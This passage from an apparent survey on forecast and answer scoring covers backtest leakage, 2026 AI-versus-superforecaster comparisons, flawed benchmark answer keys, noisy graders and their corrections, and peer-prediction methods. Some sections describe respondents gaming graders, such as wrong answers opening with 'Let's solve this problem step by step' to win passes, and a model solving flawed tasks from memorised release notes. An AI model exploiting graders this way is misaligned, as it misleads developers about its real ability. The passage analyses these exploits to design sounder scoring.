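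### Waiting for an outcome

Early results can be misleading even if the scoring rule is proper. Metaculus gives the example of ten five-year questions, each with a 50% chance of resolving "yes" this week and otherwise resolving "no" after five years. An optimist predicts 99% on all ten. After a week, about five have resolved, all of them "yes", and the optimist's average Brier score is 0.0001. After five years, when the rest have resolved "no", the average is about 0.49. Metaculus keeps early-closing questions in their original five-year ranking, so the optimist can't win a one-year medal with them.

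A long wait can also weaken the incentive to be honest. Sempere and Lawsen quote a leading forecaster on whether the US government would sue Apple, Amazon or Facebook over antitrust. A "yes" would earn him many points soon, while a "no" would come years later, when he probably wouldn't care about his score. He therefore had a reason to report too high a probability, even though the scoring rule would eventually have penalized him for it.

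Some contests give provisional scores before questions resolve. Until a market question resolved, ForecastBench (2025) scored forecasts on it against the crowd's current forecast. Such scores are available immediately, but they measure agreement with the crowd. If the crowd is at 40%, a forecast of 40% gets the best provisional score, even when a model has good reasons to say 70%.

GJ Open makes the final decision on whether an outcome meets a question's terms, generally relying on credible news reports. In disputed cases it may consult outside experts or void the question. It usually resolves questions about economic data by the first published figure, even if a later revision would change the answer. Forecasters therefore have to predict how the organisers will resolve the question, which can differ from what happens.

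More precise criteria would prevent some disputes, but they can make a question less useful. For example, a question about whether one country will invade another could specify how many troops must advance and how far, but it would then miss an invasion that took another form. GJ Open leaves some questions broad for this reason, and advises people who dislike the uncertainty to choose narrower ones.

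Nobody earns points on a void question, just as if everyone had skipped it. This causes no trouble for conditional questions, such as "If the bill passes, will the minister resign?" GJ Open voids these when the condition isn't met, so forecasters should report how likely the minister is to resign if the bill passes.

Voiding distorts forecasts when it depends on the answer. Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening, but if it happens, there is a 50% chance that a dispute will void the question. The question then has a 30% chance of resolving "yes", a 40% chance of resolving "no" and a 30% chance of not counting. The best forecast is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.4), about 43%. Anyone who reads that as the chance of the event will underestimate it by 17 points.

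### Testing models on the past

Developers who don't want to wait a year to learn whether a new language model forecasts well can backtest it, which means giving it questions that have already resolved and trying to limit it to information from before the outcomes. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways the answers can leak.

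The choice of questions for a backtest can reveal their answers. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, and a researcher uses the question in a backtest in 2025. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a "yes" couldn't have been confirmed yet. A model that knows the date of the test can deduce that the answer is "no" without knowing anything about her health. Similarly, if "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" has resolved by 2024, the answer must be "yes". Paleka and colleagues found that the answers to at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset, and at least 10% in another, could be deduced this way. They recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

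Researchers can also write questions from news reports after the event, but newspapers mostly report things that happened. One dataset asked whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street, which nobody would have thought to ask in advance. Even simple classifiers could use such clues to answer over 80% of that dataset's yes-or-no questions correctly.

Search engines also leak information about later events, even when results are restricted by date. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, and the city's Institute of Virology featured prominently, although it became widely known only during the Covid-19 pandemic. The pages may have been old, but the search engine ranked them using later data. Another search returned a page supposedly from January 2024 that mentioned a Nobel Prize announced that October.

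A model's training data may extend past its official cutoff date. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 responded that it had no information about a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that year. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the date of their meeting, 15 November. The date could have been a guess, though, because in October newspapers had already discussed a possible November meeting.

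Epoch AI's *BTF-3* describes a backtest that deals with the search problem by giving models a frozen snapshot of the internet. Its 1,907 questions have already resolved, so it can score a new model immediately. A model may still have learned the answers in training, so the questions also need to be recent enough to prevent that.

Leaks make it harder to decide when a model should answer. Suppose a model gets 70% of genuine forecasts right, but a backtest leaks the answers to a tenth of its questions. The model will appear to be right 73% of the time. If the threshold for answering is 72%, the backtest would suggest that the model should answer when it should abstain.

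A backtest can also be misleading without any leaks, because one event may decide many of its questions. Suppose ten questions all depend on an election that either of two parties is equally likely to win. A model that gives the true odds, 50% on each question, gets a Brier score of 0.25. A model that treats one party's win as certain has a worse expected score, 0.5, but a 50% chance of a perfect score and first place. If many models are tested, the winner may well be one that guessed the election result by luck. Paleka and colleagues suggest testing models over several separate periods, each with a different starting date.

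These problems are serious enough that a narrow win over human forecasters in a backtest isn't convincing, though Paleka and colleagues don't claim to have shown that published results would be worse without them. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes one such win, where a model scored 0.0934 and the human crowd 0.0952 on 177 questions. The model was ahead only after a statistical adjustment that the researchers didn't apply to the crowd, and the result wasn't replicated on another set of questions.

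### Live tests in 2026

Live tests avoid most of these leaks, because nobody knows the answers when models submit their forecasts. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. A system from Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. The institute cautioned that the margins of error overlapped substantially and that the superforecasters' forecasts dated from 2024.

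Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by superforecasters, objected to the comparison. Its *Not So Fast* argues that the humans worked mostly alone and had little chance to update their forecasts, which they normally discuss and revise. It also questions how much of the AI systems' success comes from copying market prices. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given.

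Dominus compared 527 entries with the market prices that ForecastBench shows to entrants. By August 2026, 442 had done significantly worse than the price, and none had done significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the price. ForecastBench's own basic models improved greatly when given the price, but would have done better still by submitting it unchanged.

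In the human comparison, 39 superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, and two years later only 57 of their 90 market questions had resolved. Their published score on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts hadn't changed. Dominus attributes the fall to the contest's market questions becoming harder on average, since the score's scale depends on the difficulty of all of them.

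Metaculus's live comparisons were less favourable to AI. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a team of Metaculus's best human forecasters beat a team of the best bots in all four quarterly contests from mid-2024 to mid-2025, though one of those wins could have been due to chance. The best humans were still ahead of individual bots on Metaculus's leaderboard in May 2026.

A bot can also look better than it is when human entrants skip questions. In Metaculus's Spring 2026 Cup, a bot built on Claude 4.5 Sonnet came 33rd among 1,130 human entrants, in the top 3%. But only 54 of those people had forecast on more than three quarters of the questions, and among them the bot also ranked 33rd, in the bottom half.

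## What happens when the answer key or the grader is wrong?

In both tests and forecasting contests, official verdicts can be wrong because the answer key contains errors or the grader rejects a correct answer. Audits in 2026 found many such errors, even in tests that experts had written and checked.

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. In May 2026, a notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reported in June that 42% of the problems had errors. Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12. FrontierMath gives 0 for both a wrong answer and no answer, so these errors could change a model's score but gave it no reason to abstain.

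In coding benchmarks, the answer key is a set of automated tests that the submitted code has to pass. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. At least six software engineers reviewed each one, and 59.4% of the audited problems had serious flaws. The most common flaw was a test that required details the problem didn't specify. One test required a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the problem, so correct code that used another name failed.

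OpenAI chose those 138 problems because its o3 model didn't solve them consistently in 64 attempts, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the 500, and the other 362 may contain more. Problems with overly lax tests are especially likely to be among those 362, because models pass such tests.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing it. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. A researcher working with AI agents judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of all tasks), while a separate review with five engineers on each task found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some tests rejected correct code, and others accepted incomplete fixes. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a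 separate audit of the full set, which found that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable, a figure that excludes overly lax tests.

### Graders of short answers

A key can also be correct but incomplete. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, tested graders on short answers to factual questions. Human annotators looked up the facts for 400 answers and reached a verdict on 384. A language model that compared each answer with a list of reference answers passed 2.7% of the wrong ones and failed 19.8% of the right ones. In earlier tests, most right answers that failed did so because the list was incomplete.

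Other studies make language models look like better graders. In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026), a model agreed with two human annotators on 400 short answers about as well as the annotators agreed with each other. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) reports 98.0% agreement between a model and a human on questions with a single answer. But the humans in these studies worked from the same reference answers or grading guidelines as the model, so if the key is wrong, they can all agree on the wrong mark.

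Two graders can also err in opposite directions on the same kind of question. *Synthetic Data Generation & Multi-Step RL for Reasoning & Tool Use* (2025) reports a hand check of 100 mathematics grades. Gemma-2-27b had a 15% false-pass rate and no false fails, while GPT-4o had a 10% false-fail rate and no false passes. All the errors involved units of measurement.

### How errors move the threshold

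Let f be the probability that the grader passes a wrong answer, and m the probability that it fails a right one. Assume that it can at least tell an answer from an abstention, which isn't always easy. A respondent with probability p of being correct can pass by being right and getting the right mark, with probability p(1 − m), or by being wrong and getting the wrong mark, with probability (1 − p)f. The total is

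f + (1 − m − f)p.

If a pass earns 1, a fail 0 and an abstention t, answering is better when this total exceeds t, which means

p > (t − f)/(1 − m − f).

This assumes m + f is below 1, so right answers are more likely to pass than wrong ones. The table shows the new threshold when t = 0.75.

| Grader | f | m | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Harsh | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.82 |
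| Lenient | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| Gemma-2-27b on mathematics | 0.15 | 0 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o on mathematics | 0 | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| Feng and colleagues' reference-based grader | 0.027 | 0.198 | 0.93 |

A harsh grader makes respondents abstain too often. Someone who is 80% sure should answer, but the harsh grader in the table would pass only 73% of such answers, so abstaining scores better. A lenient grader has the opposite effect. Someone who is 72% sure should abstain, but the lenient grader would pass 76% of their answers, so answering scores better.

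In extreme cases, p no longer affects whether someone should answer. At t = 0.75, nobody should answer, even if they are certain, when the grader fails more than a quarter of right answers, and everybody should answer when it passes more than three quarters of wrong ones.

Whether a grader counts as harsh depends on the penalty, L. The threshold stays the same only if f = L × m, where f is the rate at which the grader passes wrong answers and m is the rate at which it fails right ones. At t = 0.75, L is 3, so f must be three times m. A respondent at the threshold is right three times as often as wrong, which gives the grader three times as many chances to fail a right answer as to pass a wrong one. A grader that makes both errors 5% of the time therefore raises the threshold from 0.75 to 0.78.

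Respondents can make these adjustments only if they know how the grader behaves. But a harsh grader can make a model abstain too often even when the model has no information about the grader, if developers use the grades to adjust the model's stated confidence. In a pilot study by Feng and colleagues, two models answered factual questions and stated their confidence. The researchers then used grades from a program to choose rules for adjusting that confidence. The program passed an answer only if it exactly matched a reference answer. On the 141 answers used for testing, it failed 48 of the 115 right answers and passed none of the 26 wrong ones.

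The chosen rules improved the Brier score by 0.239 when the program graded the answers, but worsened it by 0.103 when humans did. At a threshold of 0.8, for every hundred answers, the rules would have withheld about 57 more right ones and only about 8 more wrong ones. On a second set of questions, the harm was much smaller, 0.017, and could have been due to chance.

For example, the model was 100% confident in one of the answers, and the adjustment lowered this to 72%. The answer was right, so the Brier loss should have been 0 before the adjustment and 0.08 after it. The program marked the answer wrong, which made the losses 1 and 0.52. The adjustment therefore appeared to reduce the loss by 0.48, when it should have raised it by 0.08.

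### Correcting the grade

A scorer who knows f and m can undo the shift. Let g be 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and replace it with

(g − f)/(1 − m − f).

With f = 0.05 and m = 0.10, a pass is worth 1.118 points and a fail −0.059. A right answer then earns 0.9 × 1.118 − 0.1 × 0.059 = 1 on average, and a wrong one earns 0.05 × 1.118 − 0.95 × 0.059 = 0. The expected score of answering is p again, and an abstention still earns t, so the threshold returns to t. Individual marks can still be wrong, since a wrong answer that passes now earns 1.118.

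*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to correct the rewards for single answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to the pass rate on a whole test. The formula goes back to Rogan and Gladen, who used it in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test. In an example from Lee and colleagues, f is 0.3 and m is 0.1, so models with true accuracies of 60% and 90% have pass rates of 66% and 84%. The formula recovers the true accuracies from these pass rates.

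Scores for probabilities need the same correction. A respondent who is 80% sure has a 73% chance of passing with the harsh grader, so they get the best expected score under an uncorrected Brier score by reporting 73%. Ferro (2017), *Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error*, describes this problem in weather forecasting, where the record of what happened may be wrong, and proposes corrected scoring rules. For the Brier score, (y − q)² equals y(1 − 2q) + q² because y is 0 or 1, and the scorer can replace y in this second expression with the corrected grade.

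Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, prove that a strictly proper rule stays strictly proper after this kind of correction, unless the two error rates add up to 1. In that case, right and wrong answers are equally likely to pass, so the grade contains no information. When the scorer never learns the truth, they estimate the error rates from other respondents' reports.

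### What the correction costs

The corrected grade is right on average but varies more from answer to answer. If r is the probability of a pass, its variance is

r(1 − r)/(1 − m − f)².

For a respondent with p = 0.8 scored by the harsh grader, this is 0.27, compared with 0.16 if the scorer knew the truth. The scorer therefore needs about 1.7 times as many answers to measure accuracy with the same precision. If f and m were both 0.3, she would need about nine times as many. As m + f approaches 1, the denominator approaches 0 and the required number of answers grows without limit.

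The scorer also has to find out f and m, usually by having people check some of the grades. Suppose there are N graded answers, and people have checked C right answers and W wrong ones. If a is the true accuracy, the variance of the corrected accuracy is approximately

[r(1 − r)/N + a²m(1 − m)/C + (1 − a)²f(1 − f)/W]/(1 − m − f)².

Grading more answers shrinks only the term that contains N, the number of graded answers. With a = 0.8, the harsh grader, and 100 checked answers of each kind, the standard error can't fall below about 0.029, even with a million graded answers. Two standard errors are then at least about 0.058, which is more than the gap between an accuracy of 0.80 and a threshold of 0.75.

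The scorer can reduce the standard error to about 0.024 by dividing the 200 checks unequally, with 169 for right answers and 31 for wrong ones. Right answers get more checks because most answers are right, so most of the uncertainty here comes from m. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten checks on each kind of answer and using the results to divide the rest, although the scorer may not be able to find enough right or wrong answers in advance.

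### When the error rates vary

The formula uses one f and one m for every answer. If the rates differ between answers, it corrects only the average.

Suppose half of a model's wrong answers are plausible, such as a date one year off, and the grader passes 40% of them. The other half are absurd, and the grader passes none of them. The average f is then 0.20, and m is 0.02 throughout. After the correction, a plausible wrong answer earns 0.26 on average and an absurd one earns −0.26, although both should earn 0.

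| Wrong answers to the question | Threshold before correction | Threshold after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Absurd | 0.77 | 0.80 |

Both thresholds should be 0.75. The correction makes respondents less bold on questions where errors are plausible, but they are still too bold. On the other questions they were already slightly too cautious, and the correction makes them more so. The remaining boldness is on the questions where errors do the most harm, since a reader is also more likely to believe a plausible falsehood than an absurd one.

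The grader's error rates can also differ between models, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that using the same correction for two models can reverse their ranking. Suppose model X is right 80% of the time and model Y 78%. The grader passes 5% of wrong answers from either model, but fails 10% of X's right answers and only 4% of Y's, perhaps because X words its answers unusually. If the scorer uses the average m of 7% for both, X's corrected accuracy is 77% and Y's is 81%.

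A grader may also miss every error. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a language model that found no defects in a batch of work by AI agents that handle transactions, although human reviewers confirmed 23. The formula then estimates the defect rate as zero or less because there are no reported defects to scale up.

The rates can also change because respondents learn how to get wrong answers passed. Cai and colleagues cite tests in which language models used as graders passed between 35% and 66.8% of wrong answers that began with "Let's solve this problem step by step". Suppose a scorer accurately measures f = 0.05 and m = 0.10 and corrects for them, and a respondent then discovers an opening that raises f to 0.668 without affecting right answers. Because the correction still assumes f = 0.05, at t = 0.75 the respondent should now answer whenever they are more than about 8% sure.

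When a faulty coding test requires details that the problem doesn't state, a respondent that has seen the solution can beat one that is better at programming. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter that the problem didn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes.

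### Checking a random few

A scorer with a limited budget for careful checks can avoid relying on f and m. She has the cheap grader mark every answer, then carefully checks a random tenth of them. An unchecked answer keeps its grade g, and a checked one gets g + 10(y − g), where y is its true correctness. Each grading error she finds is multiplied by ten to account for similar errors among the answers she didn't check.

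| Answer | Score if unchecked | Score if checked | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, passed | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right, failed | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Wrong, passed | 1 | −9 | 0 |
| Wrong, failed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The expected score equals y for every answer, whatever kind of answer the grader tends to get wrong. A persuasive opening no longer helps, because a wrong answer scores 0 on average with or without it. Answering therefore gives a higher expected score than abstaining when p exceeds t, as intended. Abstentions need no checking, but the respondent mustn't know which answers the scorer will check.

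A score of −9 on one question would be hard to defend to a student, but the average over a long test is fairly stable. Suppose a respondent who is 80% accurate gives 1,000 answers, the harsh grader marks them, and the scorer can check 100 of them. If she ignores the grader and averages the checked answers, the standard error is about 0.040. If she uses the checks to estimate f and m and then applies the formula, it is about 0.037. If she combines the grades with random checks, it is about 0.031. If she already knew the error rates exactly and they were the same for every answer, the formula would give a standard error of about 0.017.

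In what statisticians call double sampling, a less accurate measurement covers every item and a more accurate one covers a random part. Al-Kandari and Lahiri use it to correct for misclassification. Answers can have different chances of being checked, as long as every answer has some chance and the scorer weights the results accordingly. Feng and colleagues checked all 167 answers on which their graders disagreed and a random 233 of the other 831, so each of those 233 counted as about 3.6 answers. This checks a larger share of the answers where errors are likely, while still catching some errors that the graders share.

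Respondents' complaints draw attention to failed answers, but checking only those leaves false passes undetected. Cai and colleagues send a random sample of rejected answers to a second grader, which helps them estimate m but gives no information about f. An exam board that hears appeals has the same problem, since no student appeals against a mark that was too high. Correcting only the false fails makes the marking more lenient and lowers the threshold for answering.

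Careful checkers also make mistakes. Feng and colleagues' two annotators disagreed on 44 of the 400 answers, and a third decided those. OpenAI's two reviews of the same 286 coding tasks differed by 49 on how many were broken. A falsehood plausible enough to fool both the grader and the checker earns a full point whether or not the scorer picks it for checking.

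## Can answers be scored when nobody learns the truth?

Every correction for a faulty grader needs someone who can find the right answer to at least some of the questions, and sometimes nobody can. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) gives the examples of side effects that only a patient can feel and the consequences of a policy that a government decided against. Forecasts for 2100 will eventually have outcomes, but today's forecasters may not live to receive their scores.

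The scorer can still compare respondents with one another. But respondents may then score higher by predicting each other's responses than by answering the question.

### Why paying for agreement fails

Suppose "yes" is the right answer to 90% of a set of questions. Each respondent has a private signal about each question, such as a half-remembered fact, which points to the right answer 80% of the time. Respondents' errors are independent. The scorer gives a respondent 1 point for matching a randomly chosen peer's answer.

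A respondent whose signal is "no" should still think "yes" is more likely. "No" signals occur with probability 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26, and the right answer is "yes" in 0.18 of that 0.26, so the probability of "yes" given a "no" signal is 0.18 / 0.26 = 0.69. A peer who reports their own signal will then say "yes" with probability 0.69 × 0.8 + 0.31 × 0.2 = 0.62. Honestly reporting "no" scores 0.38 on average, while falsely reporting "yes" scores 0.62. If everyone reasons this way, they all say "yes" to every question and get full marks, and the scorer learns nothing from their answers.

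Lehmann describes a 2004 computer game by von Ahn and Dabbish in which two players label the same picture and score if their labels match. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx is more likely to score by writing "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species.

One remedy is to subtract the agreement expected by chance, which the scorer estimates by comparing the respondent's answer to one question with the peer's answers to other questions. Peers who report their signals say "yes" 74% of the time, so a "yes" matches 74% of their other answers by chance.

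| Signal | Report | Expected agreement | After subtracting chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.38 | +0.12 |
| No | Yes | 0.62 | −0.12 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.78 | +0.04 |
| Yes | No | 0.22 | −0.04 |

Honest reports now score best. Always saying "yes" no longer helps. If everyone does it, they all score 0, because they agree just as often on different questions as on the same one. Honest respondents average about 0.065.

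*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes multi-task methods, which use respondents' reports on many questions, as the most common way to make uninformative answers earn less than informative ones. These methods need many independent questions of the same kind, so they don't suit a one-off question. They can also reward agreement about something irrelevant. Suppose everyone answers "yes" to questions with an even number of words and "no" to the rest, and half the questions have an even number. Respondents then always agree on the same question and agree half the time on different ones. Subtracting the second rate from the first gives them a score of 0.5, far more than honest respondents get.

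The honest respondent in the table answers "no" to report their signal, even though they think the right answer is 69% likely to be "yes". The scorer then works out the answer from all the respondents' signals, which can be more accurate than relying on their guesses. If seven out of ten respondents report "no" signals, there is about a 97% chance that the right answer is "no", although each of them would have guessed "yes" on their own.

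But it gives respondents no reason to abstain. If one person says "I don't know" while the others answer, that person matches nobody and scores 0. Honestly reporting a signal has a positive expected score even if the signal is right only 51% of the time. If the scorer gave 0.75 for abstaining, as in the ordinary table at t = 0.75, everyone would abstain, because no answer has an expected score above 0.12. If everyone says "I don't know" and the scorer treats it as another answer, they all get full marks for agreement before the subtraction and 0 after it.

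### Scoring a prediction about a peer

In *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) designed peer prediction for things like product reviews. It works with a single question. A buyer who has a bad experience with a highly rated eBay seller will still expect the next buyer to be satisfied, so rewarding agreement would discourage an honest complaint. Peer prediction instead uses the buyer's report to calculate a forecast of another buyer's report, and scores that forecast with a proper scoring rule.

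In the yes-or-no example, the scorer turns a "no" into a forecast that the peer will say "yes" with probability 0.62, and a "yes" into a forecast of 0.78. Under the logarithmic score, a respondent with a "no" signal expects a higher score for reporting "no" (−0.67) than for reporting "yes" (−0.74). Respondents don't need to calculate anything, but the scorer has to know the prior and the accuracy of the signals, and the respondents have to share those assumptions.

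Miller and colleagues prove that honest reporting is then a strict Nash equilibrium, meaning that anyone who departs from it loses points if the others are honest. There can be other equilibria. If everyone always says "yes", they each score ln 0.78 = −0.24, which is better than the honest average of −0.56. Anyone who switched to "no" alone would score −0.49, so nobody has a reason to switch.

Real players can find such equilibria. In an experiment by Gao and colleagues (2014) that Lehmann reviews, people played a simple peer-prediction game repeatedly and soon settled on dishonest reports that paid better. A group that received a flat fee was more honest. The experiment shows that a reward meant to encourage honesty can make people less honest, although the design favoured the flat fee because telling the truth took no effort and the many rounds gave players time to coordinate.

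Whether respondents should abstain depends on the score for a blank, which is arbitrary. Logarithmic scores are never positive, so if a blank earns 0, everyone should leave every question blank. If the scorer treats a blank as a forecast of 0.74, which is what someone without a signal would predict, a respondent with a "no" signal gains about 0.04 by reporting it and one with a "yes" signal gains about 0.005, so nobody should abstain. The scorer can choose a score between these two, but it won't correspond to a threshold for p, the probability that the respondent's answer is right.

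The Bayesian truth serum removes the need to know the prior. The scorer asks each respondent for an answer and for a prediction of how others will answer. As Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, explains, the highest scores go to answers that are more common than people collectively predicted. The usual formula is

ln(actual share of the answer / predicted share),

where the predicted share is a geometric average of everyone's predictions. A separate score rewards accurate predictions.

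Suppose a large crowd with the same signals as before reports honestly. If the truth is "yes", 20% say "no" and the crowd predicted 24%, so a "no" scores −0.19. If the truth is "no", 80% say "no" and the crowd predicted only 34%, so a "no" scores 0.85. A respondent with a "no" signal, who thinks there is a 31% chance that the truth is "no", expects to score 0.13 by saying "no" and −0.31 by saying "yes".

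Prelec claims that truthful answers maximise the expected score even for people who think they are in the minority. This requires that respondents share a prior, which the scorer needn't know, and that everyone else answers honestly. Lehmann points out that people's priors often differ considerably and that dishonest equilibria can give respondents scores at least as high as honesty does. The original method also needs a large crowd, though later versions work with two or three respondents.

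Saying "I don't know" can score well under this rule. If 60% of respondents say it and the crowd predicted 40%, each respondent who abstains scores ln 1.5 = 0.41 for that answer. But if everyone abstains and predicts that everyone will, they score 0 for their answers and can't improve their prediction scores.

Weaver and Prelec (2013) came closest to testing this in a set of experiments that asked people which names and terms they recognised. Some of the names were made up, so claiming to recognise them was much like answering when one should say "I don't know". People scored with the truth serum made fewer such claims than people paid a flat fee, even when the truth-serum group also earned a little extra for every name they claimed to know.

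In most of these experiments, the experimenters told people that honesty would maximise their score but didn't explain the formula. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" and notes that the promise may be false, since it depends on everyone else being honest. In one experiment, people saw only their running scores, without the promise, and they also claimed to recognise fewer made-up names as the survey went on. This result is better evidence for the scoring rule itself, but it comes from a single experiment.

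### Treating peers as a stand-in for the truth

The methods so far score a report by how informative it is about other reports. Surrogate scoring rules instead estimate the score the respondent would have received from an answer key. They treat a peer as a fallible grader and apply the correction for known error rates.

In the running example, the peer passes 20% of wrong answers and fails 20% of right ones. After the correction, a match is worth 1.33 and a mismatch −0.33. A respondent with a "no" signal therefore expects 0.69 from answering "yes" and 0.31 from answering "no", which are the probabilities that those answers are right. An abstention can now earn t, with t keeping its usual meaning as a confidence threshold. At t = 0.75, someone with a "no" signal should abstain, and someone with a "yes" signal, who is 97% sure, should answer.

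The scorer has to estimate the error rates from the reports themselves, which Liu and Chen do by giving each question to three respondents. Those reports fit two explanations equally well. Respondents might be right 80% of the time on questions where "yes" is right 90% of the time, or right 20% of the time on questions where "yes" is right 10% of the time. The scorer therefore also needs to know whether "yes" or "no" is more often right.

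The method assumes that respondents' errors are independent given the truth, that each person's error rates are the same on every question, and that each person follows one reporting policy throughout. With enough questions and respondents, reporting honestly is then each respondent's best policy even if some peers are dishonest, as long as the peers' reports carry information. This guarantee is stronger than an equilibrium in which everyone must expect everyone else to be honest. Liu and Chen found that, on seven sets of human judgements, the method ranked reports much as scoring them against the truth would have.

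Abstention makes peers less useful as references. Suppose each person's signal is right 80% of the time, and everyone with a "no" signal abstains. All the remaining answers are then "yes", whatever the truth is. The abstention rate still depends on the truth, since 80% abstain when the answer is "no" and only 20% when it is "yes", but a scorer who discards blanks can't use this. If everyone abstains, there is nothing to estimate, and a knowledgeable person who decides to answer has no peer to confirm the answer.

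*Replication Markets* (2020) describes a project that used surrogate scores for judgements about scientific claims. It tested the scores on predictions of art prices, where the truth was known. The paper acknowledges that when the truth of a claim is unknown, little can be said about whether the method has found the best experts.

Reciprocal scoring divides forecasters into groups and rewards each group according to how close its median forecast is to another group's, which stands in for the truth. Forecasters can receive their rewards immediately, which matters when the outcome would come too late. In one of Lehmann's examples, a manager asks how likely the firm is to go bankrupt next quarter. A forecaster who gets paid only if the firm survives has a reason to say 0%, whatever the real risk.

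Karger and colleagues (2021) tested the idea on 1,284 people, each of whom made ten forecasts. The people who tried to match the forecasts of superforecasters were more accurate than those who received a flat fee, and almost as accurate as those scored on the outcomes. They also spent as much time on the questions and consulted as many sources as the outcome group. But the superforecasters were a separate group whose own scores depended on the outcomes, so they had a reason to be honest and accurate. Lehmann notes that two ordinary groups predicting each other might behave differently, and that an expert may withhold information that the other group is unlikely to have.

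Unlike the previous methods, reciprocal scoring has no general proof that honesty is best. It works if respondents think the other group's median is a better guide to the truth than their own opinion. Someone who abstains lets the rest of the group determine the median and can still share in the reward. If everyone in both groups answers "50%", the medians match.

The XPT, a forecasting tournament that included questions on human extinction, also asked people to predict one another's forecasts. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the fifth of superforecasters who were best at this put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, and the worst fifth put it at 7%. Among subject experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. The paper suggests that the better predictors may understand the opposing arguments better. Another explanation is that people tend to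 assume others agree with them, which makes those with common opinions seem good at predicting others' forecasts.

In Srinivasan and colleagues' self-resolving market, forecasters arrive one at a time and see all the earlier forecasts. After each forecast, the market closes with some fixed probability. The last few people receive a flat fee, and everyone else earns points for moving the forecast towards the final one. If someone moves the probability from 0.5 to 0.7 and the market ends at 0.8, they score

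0.8 × ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.3/0.5) = 0.17.

Repeating the previous forecast scores 0, so it works like abstaining. If everyone reports the same probability regardless of what they know, everyone scores 0 except those who get the flat fee. An honest forecaster with new information expects a positive score if the others are honest too.

A forecaster can gain by influencing the final forecast. If everyone afterwards copies the latest probability, moving it from 0.5 to an honest 0.7 earns 0.08, but moving it to 0.99 earns 0.64. Srinivasan and colleagues prevent this by requiring enough later forecasters with independent information to outweigh any one person's influence. They prove that honesty is then an equilibrium if everyone reasons perfectly from a shared prior and each person's information is neither too weak nor too strong. They present the design as theory and call for experiments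 to test it.

### Consistency checks

A scorer with only one forecaster can still check whether that forecaster's answers are consistent with each other. If a model gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning an election that one of them must win, at least one of the forecasts is wrong.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measure such conflicts by the profit that a trader could make from them. In their imaginary market, a trader who moves a probability from q to r gains ln(r/q) if the event happens and ln((1 − r)/(1 − q)) if it doesn't. Moving both parties from 60% to 50% gains ln(0.5/0.6) on the winner and ln(0.5/0.4) on the loser, a sure total of 0.04. The inconsistency score is the largest profit that the trader can guarantee. For a claim with probability a and its negation with probability b, it is

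−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

This measure is 0 when a and b add up to 1. It is about 0.01 for forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 and about 0.06 for forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01, although both sums are 0.1 away from 1. The difference makes sense because odds of 99 to 1 against an event are a much stronger commitment than odds near even.

Paleka and colleagues applied ten consistency checks to about a dozen forecasters built on language models and compared the results with the forecasters' later Brier scores. They used 242 questions from forecasting platforms and 1,000 that a model generated from news articles. A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters were also less accurate.

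| Check | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| A claim and its negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Conditional probabilities | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

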